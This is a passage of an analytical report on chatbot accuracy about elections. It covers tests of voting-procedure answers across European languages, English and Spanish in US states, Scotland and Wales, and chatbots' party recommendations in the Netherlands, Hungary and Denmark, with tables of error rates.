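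The harm a refusal does depends on what the user can do next. The scoring rule can include this by giving a refusal the value r instead of 0, which changes the confidence threshold for answering to (c + r) ÷ (1 + c). If the chatbot declines but links to a clear official page in the user's language, r might be 0.2, and with c at 3 the threshold rises to 80%. If the authority publishes nothing the user can read, a refusal may leave that person with no information or a worse source. With r at −0.6, the threshold falls to 60%, and a chatbot with 65% confidence should now answer, with a hedge.

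A chatbot that is unsure of an answer can search before deciding whether to guess or refuse. If it is 65% sure from memory, finding a current official page may raise its chance of being right well above 75%. If it finds no such page, it can still give the parts of the answer it is sure of, such as the name of the office that sets the deadline, and leave out the date.

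## Voting rules, dates and candidates: tests across languages and small electorates

People usually use a small language to ask about a small electorate, so a wrong answer can have two causes. A chatbot that gives a Lithuanian voter the wrong registration rule may handle Lithuanian badly, or it may have too little information about Lithuanian elections in any language. More training in Lithuanian would help with the first problem, and better official sources that a search can find would help with the second.

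Testers can separate the effect of language from the effect of place by changing one at a time. If they ask about the same election in two languages, any systematic difference in the answers comes from the language, and if they ask about several elections in one language, it comes from the places and their rules. An early European test with ten languages changed both the language and the election at once.

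### Ten languages before the 2024 European election

In April 2024, two months before the European Parliament election, Democracy Reporting International published *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?*, a test of four chatbots: Copilot, Gemini, the free version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and the paid version (GPT-4). Each chatbot answered ten questions in each of ten languages, 400 questions in total. The languages were English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Polish, Portuguese, Greek, Lithuanian and Turkish, which isn't an official EU language but is the first language of many EU citizens.

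Five questions were about procedure: how to register at home, how to register from another EU country, how to vote by post, when the results would come out, and where to complain about the election. The others asked whether it was worth voting, whether the election would be fair, and which party to choose. The researchers rated each answer as acceptable, partly wrong or incomplete, or largely wrong. They accepted vague answers if nothing in them was false.

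| Chatbot | Acceptable | Partly wrong | Largely wrong | No answer | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4) | 78 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 70 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 23% |
| Copilot | 73 | 15 | 12 | 0 | 27% |
| Gemini | 39 | 15 | 12 | 34 | 41% |

The last column counts partly wrong answers as wrong. Copilot and Gemini each got 27 of 100 questions wrong or partly wrong, but Gemini attempted only 66, so the answers it gave were much less reliable. Most mistakes were about procedure. Copilot got 42% of its answers to the five procedural questions wrong or partly wrong, and these made up 21 of its 27 errors.

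The chatbots often accepted a false assumption in the question. Copilot and GPT-3.5 explained how to vote by post in France, which doesn't allow it in European elections, and three of the four chatbots did the same for Portugal. In many answers, they told people to register to vote even though their country registers voters automatically. When asked about complaints, the chatbots mostly recommended EU bodies such as the Ombudsman, although national authorities handle these complaints. Gemini gave the wrong election date in four languages, and in Lithuanian it invented an election observation mission by the European Parliament.

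The number of acceptable answers ranged from 21 to 31 out of 40, depending on the language, but the 95% intervals for the lowest and highest scores (37% to 67% and 62% to 88%) overlap slightly. Gemini declined every question in Spanish while answering most of them in the other nine languages, so Spanish lost a quarter of its possible points to these refusals alone.

Portuguese and Turkish had the most wrong answers, followed by Italian and German. This order doesn't match the amount of text available in each language. If too little text were the main cause, Lithuanian and Greek should have had the most wrong answers.

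Differences between the countries explain some of the results better than language does, because each language was tested with questions about a particular country. "How can I register to vote by mail?" is an ordinary question in Germany but a trick question in Portugal. A chatbot that always described a postal vote would do well in German and badly in Portuguese, even if it understood both languages perfectly. To find out whether Portuguese itself was a problem, the researchers would also have had to ask about Portugal in English.

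The Turkish errors show how the language of a question can lead a chatbot to give information about the wrong country. The chatbots often mixed information about Turkey's elections into their answers, although the questions named the European Parliament. English can cause the same confusion. When the researchers asked a few weeks later about registering to vote in Ireland, GPT-4 linked to the British registration site.

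Democracy Reporting International's *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* (2024) covers the second test, run on 22 and 24 May. This test repeated only the five procedural questions, in the same ten languages, and replaced GPT-3.5 with the new GPT-4o. Gemini now refused to answer any of the questions. GPT-4 gave 14 wrong or partly wrong answers out of 50, and GPT-4o gave 12.

Copilot made 11 errors, down from 21 in the first test, but it refused to answer 20 of the 50 questions, including all those in English and Portuguese. Of the 30 answers it gave, 37% were at least partly wrong, hardly changed from 42% in the first test. In one German answer, Copilot named a specific authority and deadline for complaints about the European election, but it had taken both from an article about electing staff representatives in companies.

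### The same election in two languages

*Inconsistent and Unreliable* (Weinmann and Allen, 2025) reports a more informative comparison, carried out for the same organisation in January 2025, a month before Germany's federal election. Six chatbots answered 15 questions about the electoral process in both German and English. Because the country was the same in both languages, differences between the German and English answers can't come from differences between countries.

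The reported share of false or misleading answers is 16% in German and 7% in English. These figures seem to include Gemini and Copilot, which refused every question. The published results for the other four chatbots (two versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity) add up to 20 false or misleading answers, which fits 14 of 90 in German and 6 of 90 in English. Excluding Gemini and Copilot, the rates would be 14 of 60 (23%) in German and 6 of 60 (10%) in English.

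The 13-percentage-point difference is similar to English's advantage in the 2023 Bing Chat study, but it is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 0 to 26 points, and the answers to only 15 questions provide less information than 60 independent answers would.

A *Wahlbenachrichtigung*, the notice that tells German voters where to vote, arrives four to six weeks before the election. When asked in German, all four chatbots gave false information about its date. Grok said election documents would go out from 10 February, apparently confusing the notice with postal voting papers. The chatbots also had difficulty in both languages with questions about voters abroad. Five of the eight answers to a German citizen living in Belgium were misleading or outdated.

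The clearest evidence on language comes from the United States. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), an ISD study, compared chatbots' answers in English and Spanish in June 2026. The researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, some after consulting election officials, and put each one to six models in both languages. The models could search the web, and each request appeared to come from the state it asked about.

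Before judging the answers, the team compiled everything a voter would need to know, such as deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law. An answer counted as accurate and complete only if a voter could safely act on it. If the main point was right but a missing step could lead to a rejected ballot, the answer counted as incomplete.

By this standard, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete.

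| Model | English | Spanish | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 60–64% | over 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% | 23 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% | 23 |

The Spanish range for Gemini follows from the other published figures. Every model did worse in Spanish, and chance can't explain the overall gap of 16 points. Even if the six models' answers to each question counted as a single answer, the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 27 points. For GPT-5.5 alone, a gap of 7 points could be due to chance.

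GPT-5.5 did better in Spanish than four of the other models did in English. A Spanish speaker could therefore gain more by changing chatbots than by switching to English.

About 10 of the 16 points came from incomplete answers. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, but they more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, which officials count once they confirm that the voter is eligible. The share of outdated or false answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Some answers translated terms so literally that they blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

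The question "Can I vote by mail?" had one of the largest gaps. Only 42% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. The English question for Michigan also asked whether voters had to request a ballot before every election, and the Spanish one didn't, but this affects only one state in ten and can't account for much of the gap.

Answers in English also left things out, especially when a rule was only part of the answer. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number but still counts a ballot without one if the signature matches. This exception appeared in 10 of 12 answers to a direct question about the number, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three other questions about voting by post. People who ask a broad question are thus less likely to learn about an exception than those who know enough to ask about it.

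Some of the incomplete answers may have been incomplete because no web search was run. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues also tested 50 leading questions containing false or disputed claims, such as that investigations had proved fraud in 2020. About 3% of the English answers to these questions had no links, compared with one in six of the Spanish answers.

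Yet the models rejected the false claims almost equally often, in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. Most of these claims were well known, and journalists had already checked them many times. The language gap seems to depend on the task, because a model can reject a famous rumour from general knowledge in either language but needs exact, current information to give a ballot deadline.

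The test has several weaknesses. The researchers asked each question only once per language and tested five of the six models through developer interfaces rather than the public products. They entered the questions for Meta's chatbot by hand, so its results aren't fully comparable. They chose states with recent or disputed rule changes, so the scores are probably lower than they would be nationwide.

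Stricter marking in one language is less of a concern here than in the Bing Chat study, because analysts reread all 300 answers to 25 questions with the largest differences between the languages, comparing them side by side.

Official text about American elections is mostly in English, so a model replying in Spanish usually has to translate the rule. The closest European equivalent is a Russian speaker in Latvia asking about a Latvian election. A Latvian speaker has an advantage over Spanish speakers in Ohio, because the election authority publishes its rules in Latvian. But models are trained on far more Spanish text than Latvian, so the gap between English and Latvian could be smaller or larger than 16 points.

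Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) concluded from its own tests that error rates were "significantly higher in languages other than English". The German and Spanish comparisons support this for two of the world's best-documented languages, but they can't show how much further accuracy falls in smaller languages.

### Small electorates in English

Scotland and Wales show how chatbots answer questions about small electorates in English, the best-documented language. Scotland has about as many people as Slovakia, and Wales about as many as Lithuania.

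Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. On 27 March, each service answered 75 questions about three constituencies, according to Robinson (2026) in *A Scottish Post*. Of the answers, 55.6% were entirely accurate, 25.3% were partly accurate and 8.75% were entirely wrong. The services presumably gave no usable answer in the remaining tenth or so of cases.

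Overall, 34.1% of answers contained errors. The rate was 56.4% for Replika, 46.2% for ChatGPT, 21.8% for Gemini and 9% for Grok. These four percentages fit 78 answers per service better than 75, a small discrepancy that does not affect the result.

Some answers got basic facts wrong, including the date of the election. Local Government Lawyer reported that one service invented a candidate and that answers also included made-up scandals about expenses and nepotism. These scandals are harder for voters to check than the election date, which they can find on an official website.

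The ranking differs sharply from the American one. Grok made far fewer errors than ChatGPT in Scotland, but GPT-5.5 was well ahead of Grok in the ISD test three months later. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since the 95% intervals for the Scottish error rates are 4% to 17% for Grok and 36% to 57% for ChatGPT. The questions differed, because Demos asked about local candidates and ISD mainly about procedure, and the model versions may have differed too. Whatever the reason, a chatbot's good result in one country is a poor guide to its accuracy in another.

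BBC Wales tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok just before the Senedd election on 7 May 2026. According to Summer, in *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*, journalists posed as three fictional voters and asked whom to vote for, who the local candidates were and how the voting system worked. The BBC designed the voters' profiles with the National Centre for Social Research.

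All six chatbots described the new voting system correctly, but they had more trouble with the candidates:

- Copilot placed a town in the wrong constituency.
- ChatGPT and Meta AI named people who were not on the constituency's lists.
- Gemini offered an outdated list for Blaenau Gwent Caerffili Rhymni, with the area's former member Hefin David, who had died in 2025, and a Plaid Cymru candidate who was standing elsewhere.

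Many other lists were correct but left out some or all of a party's candidates. Summer gives no error rates and mentions no questions in Welsh, so the test can't show whether Welsh speakers would have received better or worse answers.

The contrast between answers about the voting system and answers about candidates suggests that coverage affects accuracy more than the size of the electorate does. Candidates in one constituency get much less coverage than a national reform, and older pages still name their predecessors.

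Schaul and Duncan (2026) found similar errors at a local level in the United States. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, they had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. 48% of the guides didn't name the congressional district, and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so roughly 41% of all guides named the correct district.

Some of these mistakes came from unreliable websites. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT repeated an error from a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated and whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Where there is little local news, a chatbot can take its whole answer from one such site, and this could easily happen in a small European constituency.

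None of these three tests proves that chatbots make more errors about a place because it is small. To show that, Demos and the BBC would have needed a comparison, such as the same questions about constituencies in a British general election. Language cannot be the only cause of errors, since chatbots often made mistakes about Scotland and Wales in English.

The ISD test covered ten states and two languages, so it allows a rough comparison of the effects of state and language. Across both languages, about 70% of the answers were accurate and complete for Pennsylvania, the best state, and 52% for Ohio. This 18-point difference is about as large as the gap between English and Spanish. The difference between the best and worst models was about 36 points, twice as large. These figures are only a guide, because a range across ten states or six models will naturally be wider than one between two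 languages, and about half of the questions differed from state to state.

De la Fuente and colleagues point to complicated rules that had recently changed as the reason for the state results. Population doesn't explain them, as Ohio has more people than Hungary, and English text about it is plentiful. In Arizona, for example, voters whose signature doesn't match used to have five business days after a federal election to correct it, but for 2026 they have five calendar days. With an election on Tuesday 3 November, that moves the deadline from the following Tuesday to the Sunday. Five of the six models gave the old rule.

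The models' scores for Arizona were fairly close together, and none exceeded 70%. In Ohio they ranged from 30% to 83%. If every model gets the same rule wrong, the current version of the rule is probably hard to find, and a better model won't help much. If only some do, the information is available and the weaker models are missing or misreading it. A tester in Estonia could use the same comparison to decide whether to complain to the election authority or the chatbot's developer.

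### Whether the answers are improving

The best evidence of progress comes from two rounds of tests of ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, reported in *AI and Elections* (2026) by the States United Democracy Center, an American non-profit. In September and October 2025, the researchers collected 497 answers to three questions about registration and election dates in six states, and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, they found none in 402 answers.

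The second round covered only three of the six states but asked more kinds of question, including several harder ones, so easier questions probably don't explain the improvement. Google's result is less convincing because, around 2 February, the company began replacing its written summaries of election topics with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses contained only links and one short standard sentence, so they could hardly include a factual error.

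An answer without errors could still be too incomplete to be of much use. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers. Much of this came from Arizona, where at least nine people had declared. The researchers checked each statement against official websites and recorded omissions separately, so the 0% error rate doesn't include them.

Later tests of American election questions in 2026 found more errors:

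| Test | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| States United | January–February | 0% with factual errors |
| Forum AI | published in May | nearly 36% with factual errors |
| ISD, English questions | June | 12% outdated or inaccurate |
| Innovating for the Public Good | October | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate |

The Forum AI result comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health and other news, and the 36% applies to the election questions. Questions about current political news give a chatbot many more opportunities for error than "When is the primary?"

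According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good found that 5.9% of answers about voting logistics contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

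The four tests in the table used different products, questions and standards, so their results don't show that chatbots became worse during the year. States United tested only ChatGPT and Google. In the two later tests of voting procedure, ChatGPT was among the more accurate chatbots, while Claude did badly in both. Measuring a trend requires repeating the same questions under the same rules, which the two States United rounds did only in part.

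These tests include no comparable series for smaller European languages. Democracy Reporting International checked Gemini and Copilot again in October 2025 and found that both had resumed answering election questions. The check was informal and produced no error rates. The 2024 results in Lithuanian and Greek cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early versions of Gemini and Copilot, so they can't show how accurate current chatbots are in those languages.

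### Smaller languages in recent tests

The widest recent comparison across European languages covered news in general. It was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of Europe's public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages.

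The EBU's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was with sources, which were missing, misleading or wrong in 31% of answers. It describes the problem as systemic and "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". Czech Radio and Finland's Yle took part, so this conclusion draws on at least two countries with smaller languages.

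The statement that the problem was "not tied" to one assistant means only that all four had it. The same study found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers and in fewer than 25% of those from each of the other three, the EBU reports. Read the same way, the statement means that the problem appeared in every language, perhaps at very different rates, so it doesn't show that chatbots are equally reliable in all of them.

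Those rates would be hard to compare in any case, because journalists in each country judged answers in their own language, and some newsrooms may have been stricter than others. The questions were also about news, which Czech and Finnish media cover every day, whereas a rule for registering to vote from abroad may appear on a single official page.

The tests of voting rules leave out most smaller languages. In 2024, Democracy Reporting International measured accuracy in Lithuanian and Greek, with 40 answers in each language in the first round and 20 in the second. None of the election tests described here measured accuracy in Latvian, Estonian, Slovene, Irish, Basque or Catalan. The Russian propaganda tests in Latvian and the Nordic languages used questions about disputed news stories, which require different knowledge from questions about registration deadlines.

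## Matching voters to parties in the Netherlands, Hungary and Denmark

To tell a voter which party fits their views, a chatbot has to identify each party's position on the issues the voter mentions and compare it with the voter's own. Election offices don't publish these matches, but many European countries have voting advice applications that make them, and researchers in several of these countries have used the applications' data to check chatbots.

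### How a voting advice application works

A voting advice application is a website that asks voters to agree or disagree with a fixed list of statements and compares their answers with the parties' positions. The two best-known Dutch ones, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, each have about 30 questions. Depending on the country, either the parties fill in the questionnaire themselves or experts do it from party programmes. Chalkidis (2024), in *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation*, describes an application for the 2024 European election whose makers also recorded the passage that supported each party's answer.

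A fixed rule then turns the answers into a score. In the version that *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes, a party gains a point when it and the voter both agree or both disagree with a statement, and loses a point when they are opposed. If either is neutral, the score doesn't change. Here is an invented example with three parties:

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Party C |
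|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum pension | agree | agree | agree | disagree |
| Build a nuclear power plant | disagree | disagree | agree | agree |
| Lower the voting age to 16 | agree | agree | agree | neutral |
| Cut income tax | disagree | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Score | | 4 | 2 | −3 |

Many applications also let voters mark the issues that matter most to them. If nuclear power counts double for this voter, the scores become 5, 1 and −4. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, use a finer version of the same idea:

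match = −(w₁ × |x₁ − z₁| + w₂ × |x₂ − z₂| + …)

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢ is the party's position on the same scale, and wᵢ is the importance the voter gives to the issue. A match of 0 means complete agreement, and more negative numbers mean a worse fit.

### Using party profiles as ground truth

To test a chatbot, a researcher can copy one party's answers into a profile, present them as the views of an undecided voter and see which party the chatbot names. The party behind the profile is the ground truth. Suppose a tester does this ten times for each of the three parties above, with these invented results:

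| Profile | Names A | Names B | Names C | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 3 | 7 | 0 | 30% |
| Party B | 1 | 9 | 0 | 90% |
| Party C | 0 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| All | 4 (13%) | 18 (60%) | 8 (27%) | 67% |

The chatbot is right in 20 of 30 cases, a matching accuracy of 67%, but a voter with Party A's views gets the right answer less than a third of the time. The bottom row alone shows that the chatbot names Party B too often. Each party supplied ten profiles, so a perfect chatbot would name each ten times. This one named Party B 18 times, so at least eight of those answers were wrong (in fact nine were).

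A profile that copies a party's positions exactly should be easy to match, since that party agrees with it on every point. Real voters hold mixtures of views, so two parties may fit them almost equally well.

### Two Dutch parties in more than half of the answers

The Dutch data protection authority published its test on 21 October 2025, eight days before a parliamentary election. It gave fictional voter profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat and asked each for the three best-matching parties, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025). It then compared the results with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas.

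The chatbots ranked either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the green and social democratic alliance, first in more than 56% of cases. For one chatbot, the share was over 80% (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *AP warns*, 2025). Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares of first choices as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. The Christian democratic CDA and three smaller parties almost never came first, even when the profile matched their positions exactly. The CDA went on to win 18 of the 150 seats.

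Al Jazeera reports that the test used 1,500 profiles, which would be 100 for each of the 15 parties in parliament, but *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports 200 per party. If every party had the same number, a perfect chatbot would have put one of the two favourites first in 2 of 15 cases, or 13%. The actual share was 43 percentage points higher, so at least 43% of all first choices were wrong. For the chatbot with a share above 80%, the minimum is about 67%. The true error rates must be higher, because these figures leave out mistakes between the other 13 parties.

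In some of these mistakes, the chatbot may have named a party close to the right one, such as GroenLinks-PvdA for a voter whose profile came from another left-wing party. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that one party on each side had "sucked up all the votes in that corner". Even so, the voter gets a worse suggestion than StemWijzer would have offered, and the chatbots rarely suggest centrist parties.

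### Hungary's winning party, missing from the answers

In Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026, the opposition party Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, defeated Viktor Orbán's Fidesz and won two-thirds of the seats. Three weeks earlier, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe had tested whether the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini would recognise the views of a Tisza voter.

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Gemini with five profiles, one for each Hungarian party with a national list. The researchers built the profiles from party positions that the makers of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, supplied from their draft questionnaire. They gave each profile to each chatbot 20 times, ten with a request for voting advice and ten with a request for percentage matches, which produced 200 answers. They tested ChatGPT on 23 March and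 Gemini the next day, in new sessions with Hungarian settings and a Hungarian internet address. Two people independently coded every answer.

The preliminary report, published five days before the vote, covers the Fidesz and Tisza profiles. The table shows the requests for advice, with ten answers in each row.

| Chatbot and profile | Profile's party named as best match | Tisza mentioned at all | Parties not running mentioned |
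|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Fidesz | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| ChatGPT, Tisza | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemini, Fidesz | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Gemini, Tisza | 10% | 70% | 100% |

ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile. Polls suggested that DK, a small party, had no real chance of reaching the 5% needed to enter parliament, so a voter who followed the advice would probably have wasted their vote.

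Each percentage is imprecise because each row has only ten answers. Two mentions of Tisza in ten answers, for example, give a 95% interval from 6% to 51%. But Gemini gave ten right answers for one party and one for the other, a difference too large to be an accident. ChatGPT gave five and none, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time. These calculations apply only to the two profiles, in one wording, on one day.

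Requests for percentages produced similar results. ChatGPT declined in 10% of cases and otherwise always gave figures for Fidesz and DK, but never for Tisza. Gemini gave Tisza a figure 90% of the time, though it also scored Momentum, which wasn't running, in every answer. The figures also varied between answers, whereas a voting advice application would return the same figure for the same profile every time. For the same Fidesz profile, one ChatGPT answer put the match with the socialist party MSZP at 25–35% and another at 60–70%.

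Only Gemini's answers to the Fidesz profile contained an explicit recommendation. The other answers often began by declining to advise but then ranked the parties. In *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI*, written for Liberties, Arning (2026) concludes that the chatbots ended up favouring the ruling party, but that nothing suggests this was intentional.

The full report followed in July and covers all five profiles. Simon summarises it in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* and confirms that both chatbots often failed to identify the right party and changed their answers between identical requests. According to GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice*, 96% of the responses mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot. GMX also writes that ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of cases, whereas the April report had said it never made Tisza the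 main option. If there were ten answers, the two accounts would differ by only one answer.

Fact-checkers at the Hungarian site Lakmusz tried something else a few days before the vote. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok questions built on the two parties' campaign messages, such as which party a voter should choose to stop Brussels from abolishing pensioners' two extra payments a year. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, published by the European Digital Media Observatory, reports how many answers repeated something inaccurate:

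| Chatbot | Errors on Fidesz messages | Errors on Tisza messages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 | 1 |
| Copilot | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini | half of the answers | 1 |
| Grok | 5 of 8 | 1 |

ChatGPT did best here, although it had been the worse of the two at recognising a Tisza voter. Rejecting a false claim about pensions evidently takes different knowledge from placing a party on a list of issues. Copilot mostly repeated Tisza's messages, while Gemini and Grok mostly repeated Fidesz's, so the four chatbots did not share a bias towards one side. About eight questions per party are too few to rank the chatbots reliably.

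### Danish parties that some models never chose

Denmark's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence in Society tested the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, along with Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models, in February and March 2026. The researchers built fictional voters from candidates' answers to a Danish newspaper's candidate test and asked the models to recommend a party. They gave the models no background information, so the models relied only on what they had learned in training.

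The University of Copenhagen reports that the models disproportionately often chose the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance. Some models never made the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The university gives no percentages.

Profiles based on candidates are more realistic than copies of a party's official positions, but they make weaker ground truth. A Conservative candidate with unusual views on climate may be closer to another party. The recommendations also shouldn't be evenly spread if some parties had more candidates than others. Researchers can avoid both problems by comparing each recommendation with the match that the candidate test would calculate.

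The Danish team also had the models respond to the candidate test's statements for themselves. Their answers placed all of them at the centre or left of centre, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

### Why chatbots name the wrong party

Outdated training data seems to explain Tisza's absence from ChatGPT's answers. In *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, a commentary in the newspaper Népszava, Rónay (2026) argues that fifteen years of text about Fidesz in government outweighed the short record of a party that rose quickly after 2024. The many mentions of parties that had dropped out support this explanation. But Tisza had already won almost 30% of the vote in the European election of June 2024, and Gemini mentioned it in seven of ten answers to the Tisza profile, though it chose the party only once. Gemini could therefore name the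 party but apparently lacked information about what it stood for.

A party's newness explains much less about chatbots' recommendations in the Netherlands and Denmark. The CDA governed the Netherlands for decades and Venstre is one of Denmark's oldest parties, yet chatbots passed over both. JA21, a Dutch right-wing party founded in 2020, received a surprisingly high number of recommendations, according to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien. In Denmark, models favoured the Moderates but neglected the Denmark Democrats, although both parties date from 2022.

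A better explanation for these cases is that models are more accurate about some parties' positions than others'. Chalkidis tested this by asking two open models from 2023 to predict how 27 parties had answered the statements in a voting advice application. The larger one, Mixtral, was right 82% of the time on average, but its accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across political groups. It did best on groups with a distinct profile, such as the Greens and the far right, and worse on the centre-right.

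An error rate of 18% can send a voter to the wrong party. Suppose a voter agrees with one party on all 30 statements. The model would get five or six of that party's positions wrong, lowering the party's score from 30 to about 19 under the simple rule above. A rival that disagrees with the voter on four statements would score 26 − 4 = 22 and win if the model made no mistakes about its positions. A model can therefore match supporters of less familiar parties to a more familiar neighbour, which is the pattern in the Netherlands. This explanation fits Denmark less well because the Moderates are in the centre.

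A general political leaning fits the results less well. The parties the chatbots favoured were on opposite sides in the Netherlands, and on the left, in the centre and on the right in Denmark. In the Danish study, the models' own answers put them closest to two parties that were not among the three they recommended too often. Atkinson and Saproza found that Gemini 3 Flash recommended the far-right AfD to German voters about 1.5 times as often as a conventional matching formula did. It doesn't look as if the chatbots simply recommend parties that share their leaning, though a left-leaning model could still misjudge parties in ways that favour the right.

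Random variation is the easiest explanation to check. Liberties repeated each request, so it could distinguish random variation from a lasting bias, and it found both. The percentages varied between repetitions, while Tisza remained absent from ChatGPT's figures. The Dutch test used so many profiles that it is practically impossible for two parties to have received more than half of the first choices by chance.

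The University of Copenhagen also suggests that models trained mainly on English and often American text may know little about Danish politics. English reports tend to describe a foreign party system through its most prominent leaders and a single left-right scale. When Chalkidis let the models search the web in English, they used Wikipedia, Politico and the Guardian most, even though most of the parties were German, French, Italian or Spanish. The search improved Mixtral's accuracy by only about 3 percentage points. Giving it the passage that experts had chosen from the party's own material raised its accuracy to 91%.

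None of the three national studies gave a chatbot the same voter profile in two languages, so they can't measure differences between languages. Damião and colleagues asked "Who should I vote for?" in four languages before the 2024 European election, but they used every language except German for only one country, so their results can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of which parties were running.

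The Hungarian design would need only a small addition, the same profiles in English. Testers would have to run them with search both on and off, because searches in Hungarian and English return articles from different news outlets.

An American audit shows how to keep random variation out of such a comparison. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 people asked ChatGPT the same questions in their own accounts before the November midterms, twice with its memory of past conversations and twice without. The researchers measured the difference between answers given with and without memory, then subtracted the difference between two answers given under the same setting. With memory on, answers shifted slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. A tester could use the same method to compare answers in Hungarian and English.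 The result also suggests that regular users may receive somewhat different answers from those in the Hungarian test, which used new sessions.

### Whether chatbots should give this advice

The Dutch authority called on companies to stop their chatbots from being used for voting advice. Van der Burgt compared requests for such advice to questions about improvised weapons, which chatbots already decline to answer. Simon asks for slightly less, saying that companies should offer personal voting advice only if it meets high standards of accuracy, consistency and transparency, and should otherwise direct people to official sites or trusted voting advice applications.

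According to Atkinson and Saproza, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT in 2024 not to recommend candidates, even when a user explicitly asks. In the American audit, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Hungarian results show that such a rule may achieve little, because a ranked list of parties steers the voter without an explicit recommendation.

After the BBC's similar test in Wales in May 2026, OpenAI said ChatGPT gave accurate and objective information but could make mistakes, Summer reports. Google said it had designed Gemini to give a "balanced" view of politics, and Microsoft said Copilot encouraged users to verify details. The companies were responding to the Welsh test, not the Dutch, Hungarian or Danish findings, and none addressed the problem of chatbots omitting a leading party.

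Atkinson and Saproza make the strongest case for allowing chatbots to give voting advice. They took 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election and told Gemini 3 Flash each person's views on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. The party Gemini recommended was closer to the person's views than the one they had voted for in a slim majority of cases, and further away in just over 10%. People with little education or interest in politics, whom voting advice applications seldom reach, stood to gain most.

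Gemini agreed with the conventional formula for just under 70% of the voters. That is much better than one would expect from the Hungarian results, but the task was easier, with three broad issues and seven parties about which plenty has been written. Gemini almost never recommended Die Linke or the newer BSW, so it was of little use to their supporters despite the good average. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge that people also vote for reasons that the three issues don't cover.

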